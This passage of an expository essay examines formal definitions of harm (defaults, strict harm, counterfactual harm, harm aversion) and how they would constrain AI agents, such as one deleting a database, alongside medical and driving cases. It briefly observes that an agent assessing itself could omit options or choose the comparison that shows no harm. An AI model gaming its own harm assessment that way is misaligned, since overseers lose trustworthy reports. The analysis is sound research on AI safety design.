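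A strict restriction on doing harm can also prevent an agent from doing anything. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost everything we do will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, we should be as passive as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that the restriction applies only to behaviour that increases someone's risk of harm as judged beforehand. A restriction on an agent needs a similar limit, or any command with unpredictable effects could breach it.

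It is unclear how far the arguments for the distinction extend to machines. Kamm observes that a machine can violate a victim's moral status as a person can, so reasons based on the victim still apply. Reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine without subjective experience. This affects the constraint against doing harm and the permission to allow it differently. Woollard defends the permission by arguing that our bodies and belongings would not really be ours if we always had to use them for others. That argument doesn't cover an agent with no belongings and no life of its own. If the agent may leave the scheduled job alone, there must be another reason, such as the risk that it has misunderstood what the job is for, or the company's wish to decide for itself which jobs run.

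## Deciding whether what the agent caused was a harm

An agent that empties a folder of temporary files has caused their loss, but it has probably harmed nobody. To find harm we must also judge the outcome, and philosophers usually do this by comparison. On the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely discussed account of harm, an act harms a person who would have been better off without it. Let the utility *u* be a number for how well off the person is, *o* the actual outcome, and *o″* the outcome that would have followed otherwise. The act harms the person if

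*u*(*o*) < *u*(*o″*)

One strength of this account is that an outcome need not be bad in itself to count as a harm. Richens and colleagues mention a lottery winner who loses half the prize to a thief. The winner is still rich, but would have been richer without the theft.

### Batman's heart attack and Robin's golf clubs

The philosopher Ben Bradley raised two problems for the account. In the first, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball, which would have killed him, hits his body. The account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, because he would have been no better off without it. This is another case of preemption, and the modified definition handles it. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball killed nobody and remove the heart attack, Batman lives.

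In the second example, which *Harm* reproduces, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. A better definition of causation would not solve this problem, because Batman's decision is a but-for cause of Robin's having no clubs. Under this account, an agent would harm a company whenever it withheld a favour from the company.

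Justin Klocksiem defends the account in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022). He distinguishes between there being a harm and an agent having done harm, so there can be a harm even when no agent has done harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, in *Doing Harm*, raise three sets of problems for this approach. Bradley drew a more drastic conclusion, that "the notion of harm is a Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theory should replace it with better-behaved notions.

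### A default and a better alternative

Beckers and colleagues think that the notion can be saved. They add three things to a causal model: a variable for the person's outcome, a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome, and a default utility *d*, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as a harm. The act *X* = *x* harms the person if some alternative *x′* and some outcome *o′* meet two conditions:

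- H1: *u*(*o*) < *d*. The actual outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x′* caused *o* rather than *o′*, and *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o′*). The act, as opposed to the alternative, caused this outcome as opposed to a better one.

The act strictly harms the person if the same alternative also meets a third:

- H3: *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o″*), where *o″* is what would have happened under *x′*. The alternative would not have been worse.

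In H2, "caused" refers to the modified definition, so we may freeze other variables to reach *o′*. We freeze nothing to reach *o″*, so the two outcomes can differ. The distinction between harm and strict harm depends on that difference.

Batman's heart attack meets all three conditions if the default is that he is alive. He would also have been dead without it, but H3 allows ties. In the golf clubs example, the default is that Robin has none, so H1 fails and Batman did no harm.

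Beckers and colleagues require a better alternative in addition to H1 and a causal link, because for some diseases the best surgery gives only temporary relief. If the default is full health, the patient is still below it after a successful operation, and the surgeon caused that outcome. But the surgeon had no way to do better, so H2 fails. Naming an alternative is not enough by itself either. Carlson (2018) tentatively argued that making the comparative account contrastive does little to solve its problems. Beckers and colleagues combine the contrast with the default and with a definition of causation that can handle preemption.

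### The car and the fence

A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It would hit the stationary car in eight seconds, but its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to react to an alert. The software therefore considers only doing nothing or steering into the safety fence. It steers into the fence, which injures the driver, Bob. Hitting the other car would have injured him much more severely.

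Let *Car* be 1 if there is a stationary car ahead, and let *Fence* be 1 if the software steers into the fence:

*Fence* = *Car*
*HitFence* = *Fence*
*HitCar* = min(*Car*, 1 − *HitFence*)

Bob's utility is 0 if he hits the car, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 1 if he hits neither. His default utility is 1, because he is uninjured by default.

| Change | Frozen | *HitFence* | *HitCar* | Bob's utility |
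|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | None | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *Fence* ← 0 | *HitCar* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Fence* ← 0 | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bob's utility of 0.5 is below his default, so H1 holds. H2 holds because, as the second row shows, he is unhurt if we remove the swerve but hold fixed the fact that he did not hit the other car. H3 fails because, as the third row shows, without the swerve he would actually have ended up with a utility of 0. The software therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

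Bob disagrees. He says that if the software had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. We can represent his claim by giving *Fence* a third value, 2, for alerting the driver. If Bob is right, this option leads to a utility of 1 with nothing frozen. H3 then holds for it, since 0.5 ≤ 1, and the software strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle whether Bob could have managed the manoeuvre, but it shows that this is what he and the manufacturer disagree about.

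Beckers and colleagues point out that whenever an act harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative it was compared with would have strictly harmed them. In the model with two options, doing nothing would have strictly harmed Bob. A rule against all harm that also covers omissions would therefore forbid both options, while a rule against strict harm would permit the fence.

The weaker rule has a loophole. Richens and colleagues describe a thief, Alice, who notices that a better thief is about to steal Bob's only $2. She steals $1 first, which makes the second robbery impossible. Her theft has the same structure as the swerve into the fence, so it does not strictly harm Bob. The same equations also describe a case in which Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, yet many people would say that only the theft was harmful. To distinguish the two cases, Richens and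 colleagues ask what the theft did to Bob apart from its effect on the other thief, but what the shooting did overall.

Another answer is to include more of the agent's options in the model. The thief could presumably have shouted a warning, which would have left Bob with $2, so with that option included her theft is a strict harm. But the shooter was too far away to do anything else. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes half a database before a rogue process can delete all of it strictly harms the company if the agent could have stopped the process instead.

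Choices between equally bad options cause a different difficulty. Beckers and colleagues consider a parent who must choose which of two children will live. Suppose the parent chooses the first. If we hold the first child's survival fixed and switch the choice to the second, both children live, so H2 holds. The real alternative was equally bad, so H3 holds too, and either choice strictly harms the parent. Similarly, if an agent had room to save only one of two equally valuable databases, a rule against strict harm would forbid it to save either. Changing ≤ to < in H3 would remove this verdict, but it would also clear the agent in the early deletion example, where the data would have been lost anyway. A designer would do better to keep H3 and add an explicit exception for choices in which every option leaves someone below the default.

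### The tip that never comes

Batman considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The equations and utilities can be exactly the same as in the golf clubs example. Yet in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always receive them, it sounds natural to say that he harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, it does not. Beckers and colleagues get both answers by changing only the default. H1 holds if the default is the utility of receiving a tip, and fails otherwise.

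This is the isomorphism problem that Halpern and Hitchcock encountered with omissions, and the remedy is again to add information that the equations lack. The distinction between doing and allowing could not supply that information, since withholding the tip and withholding the clubs are both omissions. The default can also change within one story. If Batman is a professional golfer who has bought his caddy Robin a set of clubs every season, Robin can reasonably expect a set this year, and withholding it harms him.

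In the lost-data case, the default depends on what the scheduled job was for. If the job carried out a policy of deleting old customer records, the company expected to have no data by noon, so the default is the utility of having none. H1 then fails, and the agent that deleted the data at 10:00 did no harm, unless someone needed them during the last five minutes. If somebody scheduled the job by mistake, the default is the utility of having the data intact. The next table assumes this second default in all four variants, with a utility of 1 for intact data and 0 for lost data.

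| Variant | H1 | H2 | H3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early deletion | Yes | Yes, with the job's wipe frozen at 0 | Yes, by a tie | Strict harm |
| 2. Double deletion | Yes | Only for the two commands together | Yes, for the pair | The pair strictly harms |
| 3. Uncancelled job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict harm |
| 4. Disabled backups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict harm |

A rule built on this definition still has to count parts of causes. It also needs a separate test to distinguish doing harm from allowing it, because the agent that left the job alone has strictly harmed the company.

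Adjusting the default cannot remove that last verdict. Richens and colleagues show why with another version of the golf club example. Eve plans to rob Robin but would not dare if he were holding a club. Batman, unaware of this, keeps the clubs, and Eve robs Robin. Eve clearly harmed him, so the default must be higher than the utility of being robbed. But then Batman's decision also meets H1 and H2. Lowering the default to clear Batman would clear Eve as well, because the same default applies to Robin's outcome whichever person's act is being judged.

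Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harmed Robin but deny that this implies any blame. They treat harm as morally neutral, on the grounds that forest fires harm people too. Their position is consistent, but a restriction on an agent's conduct cannot be morally neutral, because it has to specify what the agent must not do.

Another of Richens and colleagues' examples is harder to accept. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer does not, so the soldier dies either way. The second sharpshooter kills him. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and suppose that the officer swims out, the soldier lives, so the officer's decision counts as a strict harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a simpler case of the same kind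 and attribute it to the unsolved problem of isomorphism in causation, which affects any account of harm that uses causation. In this example, comparing the officer's choice with doing nothing gives the expected answer of no harm, because he chose to do nothing.

### The rescuer who breaks an arm

Betty is drowning in a fast river. Veronica grabs her arm and pulls her out, and the arm breaks. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that the rescue harmed Betty, because Veronica could have saved her without breaking her arm. Beckers and colleagues show that whether the rescue harmed Betty depends on both Veronica's options and the default.

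| Veronica's options | Betty's default | Did the rescue harm her? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her, or pull her out by the arm | Any | No |
| The same, plus a rescue that spares the arm | Alive and uninjured | Yes |
| The same, plus a rescue that spares the arm | Drowned | No |

They consider the last row quite defensible, since getting out alive would presumably be all that mattered to Betty.

The result in the first row depends on which variables the model includes. We can add a variable for whether the river carries Betty away. It did not, because Veronica pulled her out. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the rescue, Betty is neither drowned nor injured. Against a default of being uninjured, the rescue now harms her, just as the fence harmed Bob. It does not strictly harm her in either model, because without it she would have drowned. A rule against plain harm could therefore stop an agent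 from carrying out a rescue because of a detail in the model. This is a good reason to base the rule on strict harm and to choose the list of options carefully.

With the default fixed, adding an option for a single action can turn a verdict of no harm into one of harm, but never the reverse, because one better alternative is enough to satisfy H2. An agent that judges its own conduct therefore gains by leaving options out. It also should not be able to excuse an act by pointing to what it would otherwise have done. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. Comparing his act only with that likely alternative would make it count as harmless, but H2 also allows a comparison with leaving Batman alone.

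The Halpern–Pearl definition can count too many things as causes. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a man who runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering the right combination. Under the definition, running away is a cause of the explosion because some combination would have worked. The paper proposes counting it as a cause only if he knew the combination. By the same reasoning, an agent's failure to save a database would not count as a cause of the loss if the agent could have saved it only by guessing an administrator's password, which it should not do anyway.

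*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, a paper forthcoming in *Noûs*, makes relevance central. It argues that the comparative account has trouble with preemption, overdetermination and choice because that account applies one criterion to every act. On the paper's view, each situation raises questions about what is good for a person, and only some alternatives bear directly on them. This supports the practice of restricting the list of alternatives, although someone still has to say which questions the situation raises.

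### Choosing and recording the default and the options

Philosophers have written more about how to choose a causal model than about how to choose a default. Jenn McDonald, for example, collects the principles that writers on causation share about when a model is apt. Beckers and colleagues give no method for choosing a default and knew of no earlier discussion of how to do so. They also do not expect there to be a single correct model. But their examples suggest a procedure that a company could follow.

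1. Say whose utility is at stake and who sets it. To decide whether a parent harms a child by refusing ice cream, Beckers and colleagues suggest that we might use the parent's view of the child's good.
2. Fix the default before the agent acts, and name its source, such as a contract, a retention policy or an established practice.
3. If the exact default is in dispute, ask only whether it lies above the actual outcome. H1 depends on nothing else.
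4. List the actions that the agent had the permission, the time and the knowledge to take. Include doing nothing and asking a person. Take the list from the agent's tools and permissions, not from its own account of what it considered.
5. Recompute the verdict for every default and option that someone could reasonably propose, and write down which of them change it.

For the early deletion, the record might look like this:

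| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person affected | The company |
| Utilities at noon | Data intact, 1; data lost, 0 |
| Default | 1, because the retention policy keeps these records for seven years |
| Options | Delete the data; do nothing; cancel the job; ask an administrator |
| Result | Strict harm |
| What would change it | A policy under which the records were due for deletion that morning |

The last row is the most useful when the company and the agent's developer disagree, because they can look up the policy instead of arguing about what "harm" means.

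### Does the default carry the moral judgement?

A critic will say that the definition's answers depend on the default, and that the difficult part, choosing the default, is left to whoever applies the definition. The golf clubs and tip examples have the same equations and utilities, and differ only in the default *d*. We seem to choose *d* by asking what Robin or the waiter was entitled to, which is a moral question.

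Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength. People disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain has harmed the patient, and a definition that settled the question by formula would be suspect. On their account, the two sides disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues give the same analysis of a case in which a diagnostic system that is more accurate overall than human doctors misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy.

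This reply rebuts the charge that the definition is empty, because whatever the default, H2 rules out harm where the act made no causal difference or no better outcome was available. But the reply only shows where the parties disagree, and an agent that must act at 10:00 cannot wait for them to agree. Someone has to choose its defaults in advance, and in doing so makes the moral judgement for everyone else.

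Richens and colleagues also question whether a sensible default always exists. In their example, Alice steals money from Bob's credit card and a colleague replaces the full amount, so Bob ends up with what he started with. H1 fails under the obvious default, so the theft does not count as harming him. Counting it as harm would require a default higher than anything Bob had reason to expect, and that default would have to rise with the amount Alice stole. Richens and colleagues prefer to attach the default to the agent's action instead. Beckers and colleagues answer that calling the theft harmful regardless of what happens next confuses harm with blame.

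Their answer is plausible for a finished event, but it would be a mistake as a rule for an agent. An agent could delete a database and escape any finding of harm if an engineer restored it before anyone noticed. The remedy is to include the engineer's lost hours in the outcome and to judge the command by what the agent could expect when sending it.

Halpern has since tried to derive the default instead of assuming it. *Causality, Harm, and Elections* (Lang, 2026) describes a 2025 manuscript in which Halpern and Spencer van Koevering rank possible worlds by normality and set the default to the person's utility in the worst of the most normal worlds. Lang tests the idea on the American presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes in Florida, where a third candidate, Ralph Nader, received about 97,000. Suppose we are unsure who would have won without Nader, and count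 both results as normal. The default for Gore's supporters is then the worse of the two, a Bush victory. Bush did win, so under this definition Nader's candidacy did not harm them. Lang finds this unsatisfactory, because an open contest was better for those voters than a certain defeat.

The same rule would be risky on an unreliable server. If losing a day's records is as normal as keeping them, the rule makes losing them the default, so an agent that deletes them counts as doing no harm. As with omissions, the ordering of what is normal should be based on what ought to happen.

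Alastair Norcross goes further than the critic. He holds that an act can lead to a worse world than one alternative and a better world than another, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it harms. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him and argues that many facts about who harmed whom survive his critique. An auditor does not have to settle this dispute, because once the record specifies a default and a list of options, the definition gives a definite answer relative to them. Norcross's objection applies only to claims about harm that are not relative to a default and a list of options.

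### Other things to compare with

Some philosophers have recently changed the baseline instead of adding a default. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a causal account with a historical baseline, on which an event harms people by causing them to be worse off than they were before. This handles the golf clubs example easily, since Robin has lost nothing. It would also suit software, because a company can compare its servers before and after an agent's work. But if a disk has already failed and the agent blocks an attempt to restore the data, the company is no worse off than it was before the agent acted, yet it has a clear complaint. A default on which the company gets its data back would count this as a harm.

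Another candidate is the "worse than nothing" account, on which an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. Immerman, its proponent, argues that it avoids the problem of preemption. It gives the right answer about the Joker's tear gas but not about the early deletion, because the job would have wiped the data if the agent had done nothing. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) objects that the baseline fails when an agent does several things at once. Suppose an agent deletes a database and sends a harmless status report at the same moment. If it had done nothing to the company, the data would have survived, so the report also seems to count as a harm. A causal model avoids this by giving each action its own variable, so we can remove the report and leave the deletion in place.

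Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, makes a broader objection in a paper announced in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that counterfactual accounts fail in most ordinary cases of harm, not just contrived ones, because it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. For example, if someone's bicycle is stolen, perhaps no fact settles whether the owner would otherwise have had an uneventful ride that afternoon or a serious accident.

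A deterministic causal model always determines what would have happened otherwise, because its context fixes everything the equations leave open. If Wingårdh is right, the modeller assumes that outcome by choosing the context. The assumption is fairly safe for a server, where an engineer can rerun the job and see what it deletes. It is much less safe when an agent's action affects people's later choices, for example when the agent wrongly rejects someone's job application. In such cases, we can at most give a probability for each way things might have gone.

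## Estimating harm before the agent acts

A causal test applies to one context at a time, but an agent does not know which context it is in before it sends a command. It must therefore combine the test's results across contexts into an expected harm, which it can weigh against the command's benefits.

Richens and colleagues do this with a measure they call counterfactual harm. It compares an action *a* with a default action *ā*, such as doing nothing. In any one context, the causal model determines the person's utility under each action, and

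harm = max(0, *U*(*ā*) − *U*(*a*))
benefit = max(0, *U*(*a*) − *U*(*ā*))

The agent then averages each quantity over all contexts, weighting each context by its probability. Because harm can't fall below 0 in any context, the patients a drug saves do not cancel out the patients it kills.

### Putting a price on harm

In every context, benefit minus harm equals the difference in utility, so the same holds on average:

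E[*U*(*a*)] − E[*U*(*ā*)] = E[benefit] − E[harm]

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm in return for one more unit of benefit. To make it more cautious, Richens and colleagues have it maximise a harm-penalised utility instead:

E[*U*(*a*)] − λ E[harm]

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. Each unit of expected harm already lowers expected utility by one unit, so the agent prefers an action to the default only if the expected benefit is more than (1 + λ) times the expected harm.

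Suppose that turning off the backups saves a company storage worth 0.01, that losing the data would cost it 1, and that the disk has a 1 in 200 chance of failing. The expected benefit is about 0.01 and the expected harm about 0.005. The agent turns the backups off if λ is below about 1, and leaves them on if λ is higher. But for any λ, a large enough benefit outweighs the penalty. Harm aversion therefore doesn't forbid harm, and a designer who wants a restriction also needs a limit on expected harm.

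For the two treatments with equal survival rates, Richens and colleagues assume three independent facts about each patient. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. Patients recover under Treatment 1 if they are robust or not resistant, and under Treatment 2 if they are not allergic. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of patients in each group:

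| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Recover only if treated (benefit) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Die only if treated (harm) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Die either way | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Recover if treated | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Harm-penalised utility | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

Any positive λ makes Treatment 1 the better choice. If Treatment 2 is the only drug available, the agent compares 0.8 − 0.1λ with the 0.5 it gets from treating nobody, and withholds the drug if λ is above 3.

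### An investment and a drug dose

Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

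| What the assistant maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Expected return | Multiplies the investment by 20 |
| Expected return minus a penalty for variance | Multiplies the investment if the penalty is small, and otherwise cancels it |
| Expected return minus λ times expected harm | Multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is below about 11.9, and otherwise adds the certain $10 |

The assistant that penalizes variance never takes the free $10. It treats the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them, so it prefers to cancel the investment, even though Alice would often have earned more than $80. The expected harm of cancelling is about $51, while the $10 trade can't harm her.

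The example also shows that λ is hard to choose. Even a seemingly strict harm aversion of 10 allows the assistant to turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss, because the expected gain from multiplying by 20 is $1,900, more than ten times the expected harm of about $158.

Richens and colleagues also apply the measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trial data. Utility is the reduction in a patient's symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero. The dose with the best average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, a dose with 2% less average improvement has 90% less expected harm, and one with 0.2% less improvement has half the expected harm.

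These percentages correspond to small amounts. With the model's published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points, which is why λ must be so large to change the dose. "Harm" here means only that symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug, so the calculation leaves out side effects, which a doctor would probably consider first.

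### Why scoring outcomes fails when conditions change

We can use the two treatments to reproduce the construction behind Richens and colleagues' theorem about scores that depend only on actions, circumstances and outcomes. Suppose a designer lowers the score for deaths under Treatment 2, so that the agent chooses Treatment 1. The agent then moves to a second population with the same survival rates, where everyone who dies under Treatment 1 would have recovered untreated. The expected harm of Treatment 1 is now 0.2, while that of Treatment 2 is still 0.1. The agent still chooses Treatment 1, which is now needlessly harmful.

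Retraining does not help, because the records of who received which treatment and who survived look the same in both populations. Reversing the score makes the agent choose wrongly in the first population, and if the score treats the two drugs as equal, the agent may choose wrongly in either. The full proof builds a similar pair of situations for any such score.

The harm-penalised utility avoids this problem. If another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, it scores higher for every positive λ, so the agent prefers it. But this assumes the agent knows the expected harm. The two populations differ only in what would have happened to patients if they had received the other option, so an agent with only outcome records can't tell which penalty to apply.

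### Default action or default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object to using a default action. Suppose guidelines recommend Treatment 2 and a patient dies of an unforeseeable allergic reaction to it. If the default is whatever the guidelines recommend, the doctor took the default action, whose harm is 0 by definition.

Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline, not a judgement about what the doctor should have done. To find out what the drug did to the patient, we compare it with no treatment. To assess a doctor who neglected to give Treatment 1, we use Treatment 1 as the baseline, so doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.3. For a passer-by with no duty to treat anyone, the baseline is doing nothing, so the harm is 0.

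A planning agent needs a baseline in advance, whereas an investigator can choose one to suit the question. Standard practice would be a poor baseline, because an agent that routinely destroyed files would then count as doing no harm. Doing nothing is a safer baseline. It also means that refusing to act always has an expected harm of 0, as a restriction on the agent's own conduct requires.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, see that guarantee as a flaw. They argue that this default makes no treatment preferable to Treatment 2, because a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody. That is true for an agent that only minimises harm, but with the harm-penalised utility it is true only if λ is above 3.

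Their objection about preemption is more serious for a software agent. Counterfactual harm uses the but-for comparison, so an agent that deletes data just before a scheduled job would have done so gets a harm score of 0. Richens and colleagues fix this by leaving some causal paths out of the comparison. When Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have, they compare the theft with a case where Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve, as in the actual case, doesn't either. For the early deletion, this means holding the job's wipe at 0, so that the job doesn't delete the data, as the modified definition does.

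An agent that considered four situations equally likely before sending a delete command had a degree of blame of 5/8. Its expected harm is lower on either comparison:

| Situation before the command | Harm overall | Harm with the job's path left out |
|---|---|---|
| The data are already gone | 0 | 0 |
| A second agent is about to send the same command at the same moment | 0 | 0 |
| A scheduled job will wipe the data five minutes later | 0 | 1 |
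| Nothing else threatens the data | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Leaving out the job's path does not account for the second agent. If two agents each know that the other will send the command, each calculates that sending it has an expected harm of 0, so both send it and the data are lost. A rule based on expected harm must therefore also assess the two agents' joint action.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also object that Richens and colleagues never explain when to leave out a causal path. Richens and colleagues answer that the choice is part of defining the question, as it is when researchers measure a treatment's effect. If the untreated patients in a badly designed trial receive extra nursing, researchers can measure the drug's overall effect or its effect apart from the nursing. This is a fair answer for researchers, but an agent could choose whichever comparison shows no harm.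 A designer could have the agent calculate the harm both ways and ask a person before acting whenever the results differ.

### The quantitative version of a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure the amount of harm in a single context by how far the actual outcome *o* falls short of a better outcome *o′*, but they count nothing above the default utility *d*:

max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o′*)) − *u*(*o*))

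The outcome *o′* must be one that an alternative action would have produced in the causal test, possibly with other variables held fixed. If several alternatives qualify, the harm is the largest of the resulting numbers. The harm is positive exactly when conditions H1 and H2 of the earlier definition hold.

In a restaurant example, the bill is $100, a tip of 20% is customary, and the waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, so the default utility is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she couldn't have left more than $5. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although $30 would make the waiter happiest. Unlike an agent that maximises utility, one that minimises harm can therefore stop once people have what they could reasonably expect.

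When the context is uncertain, the estimate starts from the expected harm. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores full health but kills the patient with a small probability *p*. If the default is full health, surgery has the lower expected harm. If the patient has grown used to life on the drug and the default is 0.5, the drug does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5*p*.

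Their analysis of the two treatments gives different numbers from Richens and colleagues'. They take the default to be a cured patient and compare each option with all the others. Everyone who dies under Treatment 2 counts as harmed, because the drug killed them before the disease could, so its expected harm is 0.2. Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With no treatment, half the patients die, and 92% of those would have been saved by at least one of the drugs, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46.

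| Choice | Patients who recover | Counterfactual harm (default: no treatment) | Quantified harm (default: cured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Richens and colleagues object that Treatment 1 now counts as harmful although it makes nobody worse off than no treatment would. Doctors usually describe a drug's harms by comparing patients who took it with patients who took a placebo, not with patients who each received the best drug for them.

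The two measures suit different purposes. A hospital choosing a policy has a duty to treat people, so it needs a measure that counts neglect. An agent restricted from doing harm needs a measure that does not make it responsible for every failure to help, so counterfactual harm with doing nothing as the default suits it better.

### Small risks and many people

Expected harm can conflict with what people want. Beckers and colleagues imagine a driverless car with a one in a million chance of a fatal crash on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A safe trip has a utility of 1 at the speed limit and 0.9 at the lower speed, while death has a utility of −1,000,000. With a default utility of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, yet most people would still buy the faster car.

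To match such preferences, they replace each probability with a weight before adding up the harms. If the weight of a one-in-two-million chance is 0, the speed limit has an expected harm of 0, while the lower speed still has 0.1. People can also give small risks too much weight. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that road deaths rose as a result.

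That history is a good reason not to copy the weights people give to risks into an agent. One driver may never experience a one-in-a-million event, but a fleet that makes ten million trips should expect ten fatal crashes at the speed limit and five at the lower speed. The same holds for an agent that sends millions of commands. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice open and say policymakers must weigh how people actually judge risks against how they should judge them.

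When an action affects many people, the simplest method is to add up the harm to each person. Beckers and colleagues point out that even this simple sum can rule out killing a healthy passer-by, Billy, to give his organs to five dying patients. If each person's default is the outcome expected from their present health, killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms nobody. Under the harm-penalised utility, with doing nothing as the default, killing Billy has a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1, so the agent would kill him unless λ were at least 4.

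A plain sum of harms doesn't account for who bears them. If a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 by one unit each, we would judge it differently if all 1,000 came from one poor minority than if they were affected at random. Beckers and colleagues therefore have the modeller list in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. They add a penalty α to the total if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than β.

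Suppose an agent must free up space on a server with 1,000 customers. It can do 0.01 harm to every customer, for a total of 10, or delete one customer's data, for a total of 1. An agent that minimises total harm would delete the one customer's data. If each customer is a listed group and β is 0.5, the penalty applies to that deletion, and the agent spreads the harm across all customers instead if α is above 9. Beckers and colleagues offer no method for choosing α and β.

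### What a trial cannot measure

Both measures depend on how often a patient would die under one option and recover under another. A trial never observes this, because each patient receives only one of them. It does limit the possible answers, though. Let *h* be the share of patients who die if treated but recover if untreated. For either treatment, the survival rates determine the rest of the table:

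| | Recover if untreated | Die if untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover if treated | 0.5 − *h* | 0.3 + *h* | 0.8 |
| Die if treated | *h* | 0.2 − *h* | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so *h* lies between 0 and 0.2. In general,

max(0, *D*ₜ − *D*ᵤ) ≤ *h* ≤ min(1 − *D*ᵤ, *D*ₜ)

where *D*ₜ and *D*ᵤ are the death rates with and without treatment. The range shrinks to a single number only if one of the death rates is 0 or 1.

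The values of 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2 therefore come from the assumed facts about robustness, resistance and allergy, not from the survival rates. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a reliable causal model could use the upper bound as its penalty. This is cautious, but it gives both treatments a score of 0.8 − 0.2λ, so the agent again can't tell them apart. It withholds both if λ is above 1.5.

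Extra assumptions can narrow the range of possible harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that shortens a list of possible answers and requires a human expert to choose from it. The software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shorter list. If we assume that removing wrong answers never turns an expert's correct choice into a mistake, the harm is the share of cases where the expert was right alone and the software removed the correct answer. Researchers can measure that share before anyone uses the software.

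No experiment can check this assumption for an individual choice. Straitouri and colleagues show that a weaker version, which concerns only average success rates, can be tested but gives a range instead of a single number. In tests using people's labels for noisy photographs, every system that shortened the list did some harm under the stronger assumption, and the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on average harm. This approach provides the cap that harm aversion lacks and shows how much accuracy is lost by applying it.

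Harm can be easier to estimate for a software agent than for a doctor, because an engineer can copy a server, run the same job with and without the agent's command, and see both outcomes. Nobody can run this comparison on a patient, or on a customer who might have left anyway.

### Should harm that nobody can observe count?

*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) contrasts counterfactual harm with what it calls interventionist harm. A treatment does interventionist harm if patients with the same known features would do worse on average with it than without it. A randomised trial can establish this directly. For example, if two treatments each raise the survival rate of such patients from 50% to 80%, neither does interventionist harm compared with no treatment.

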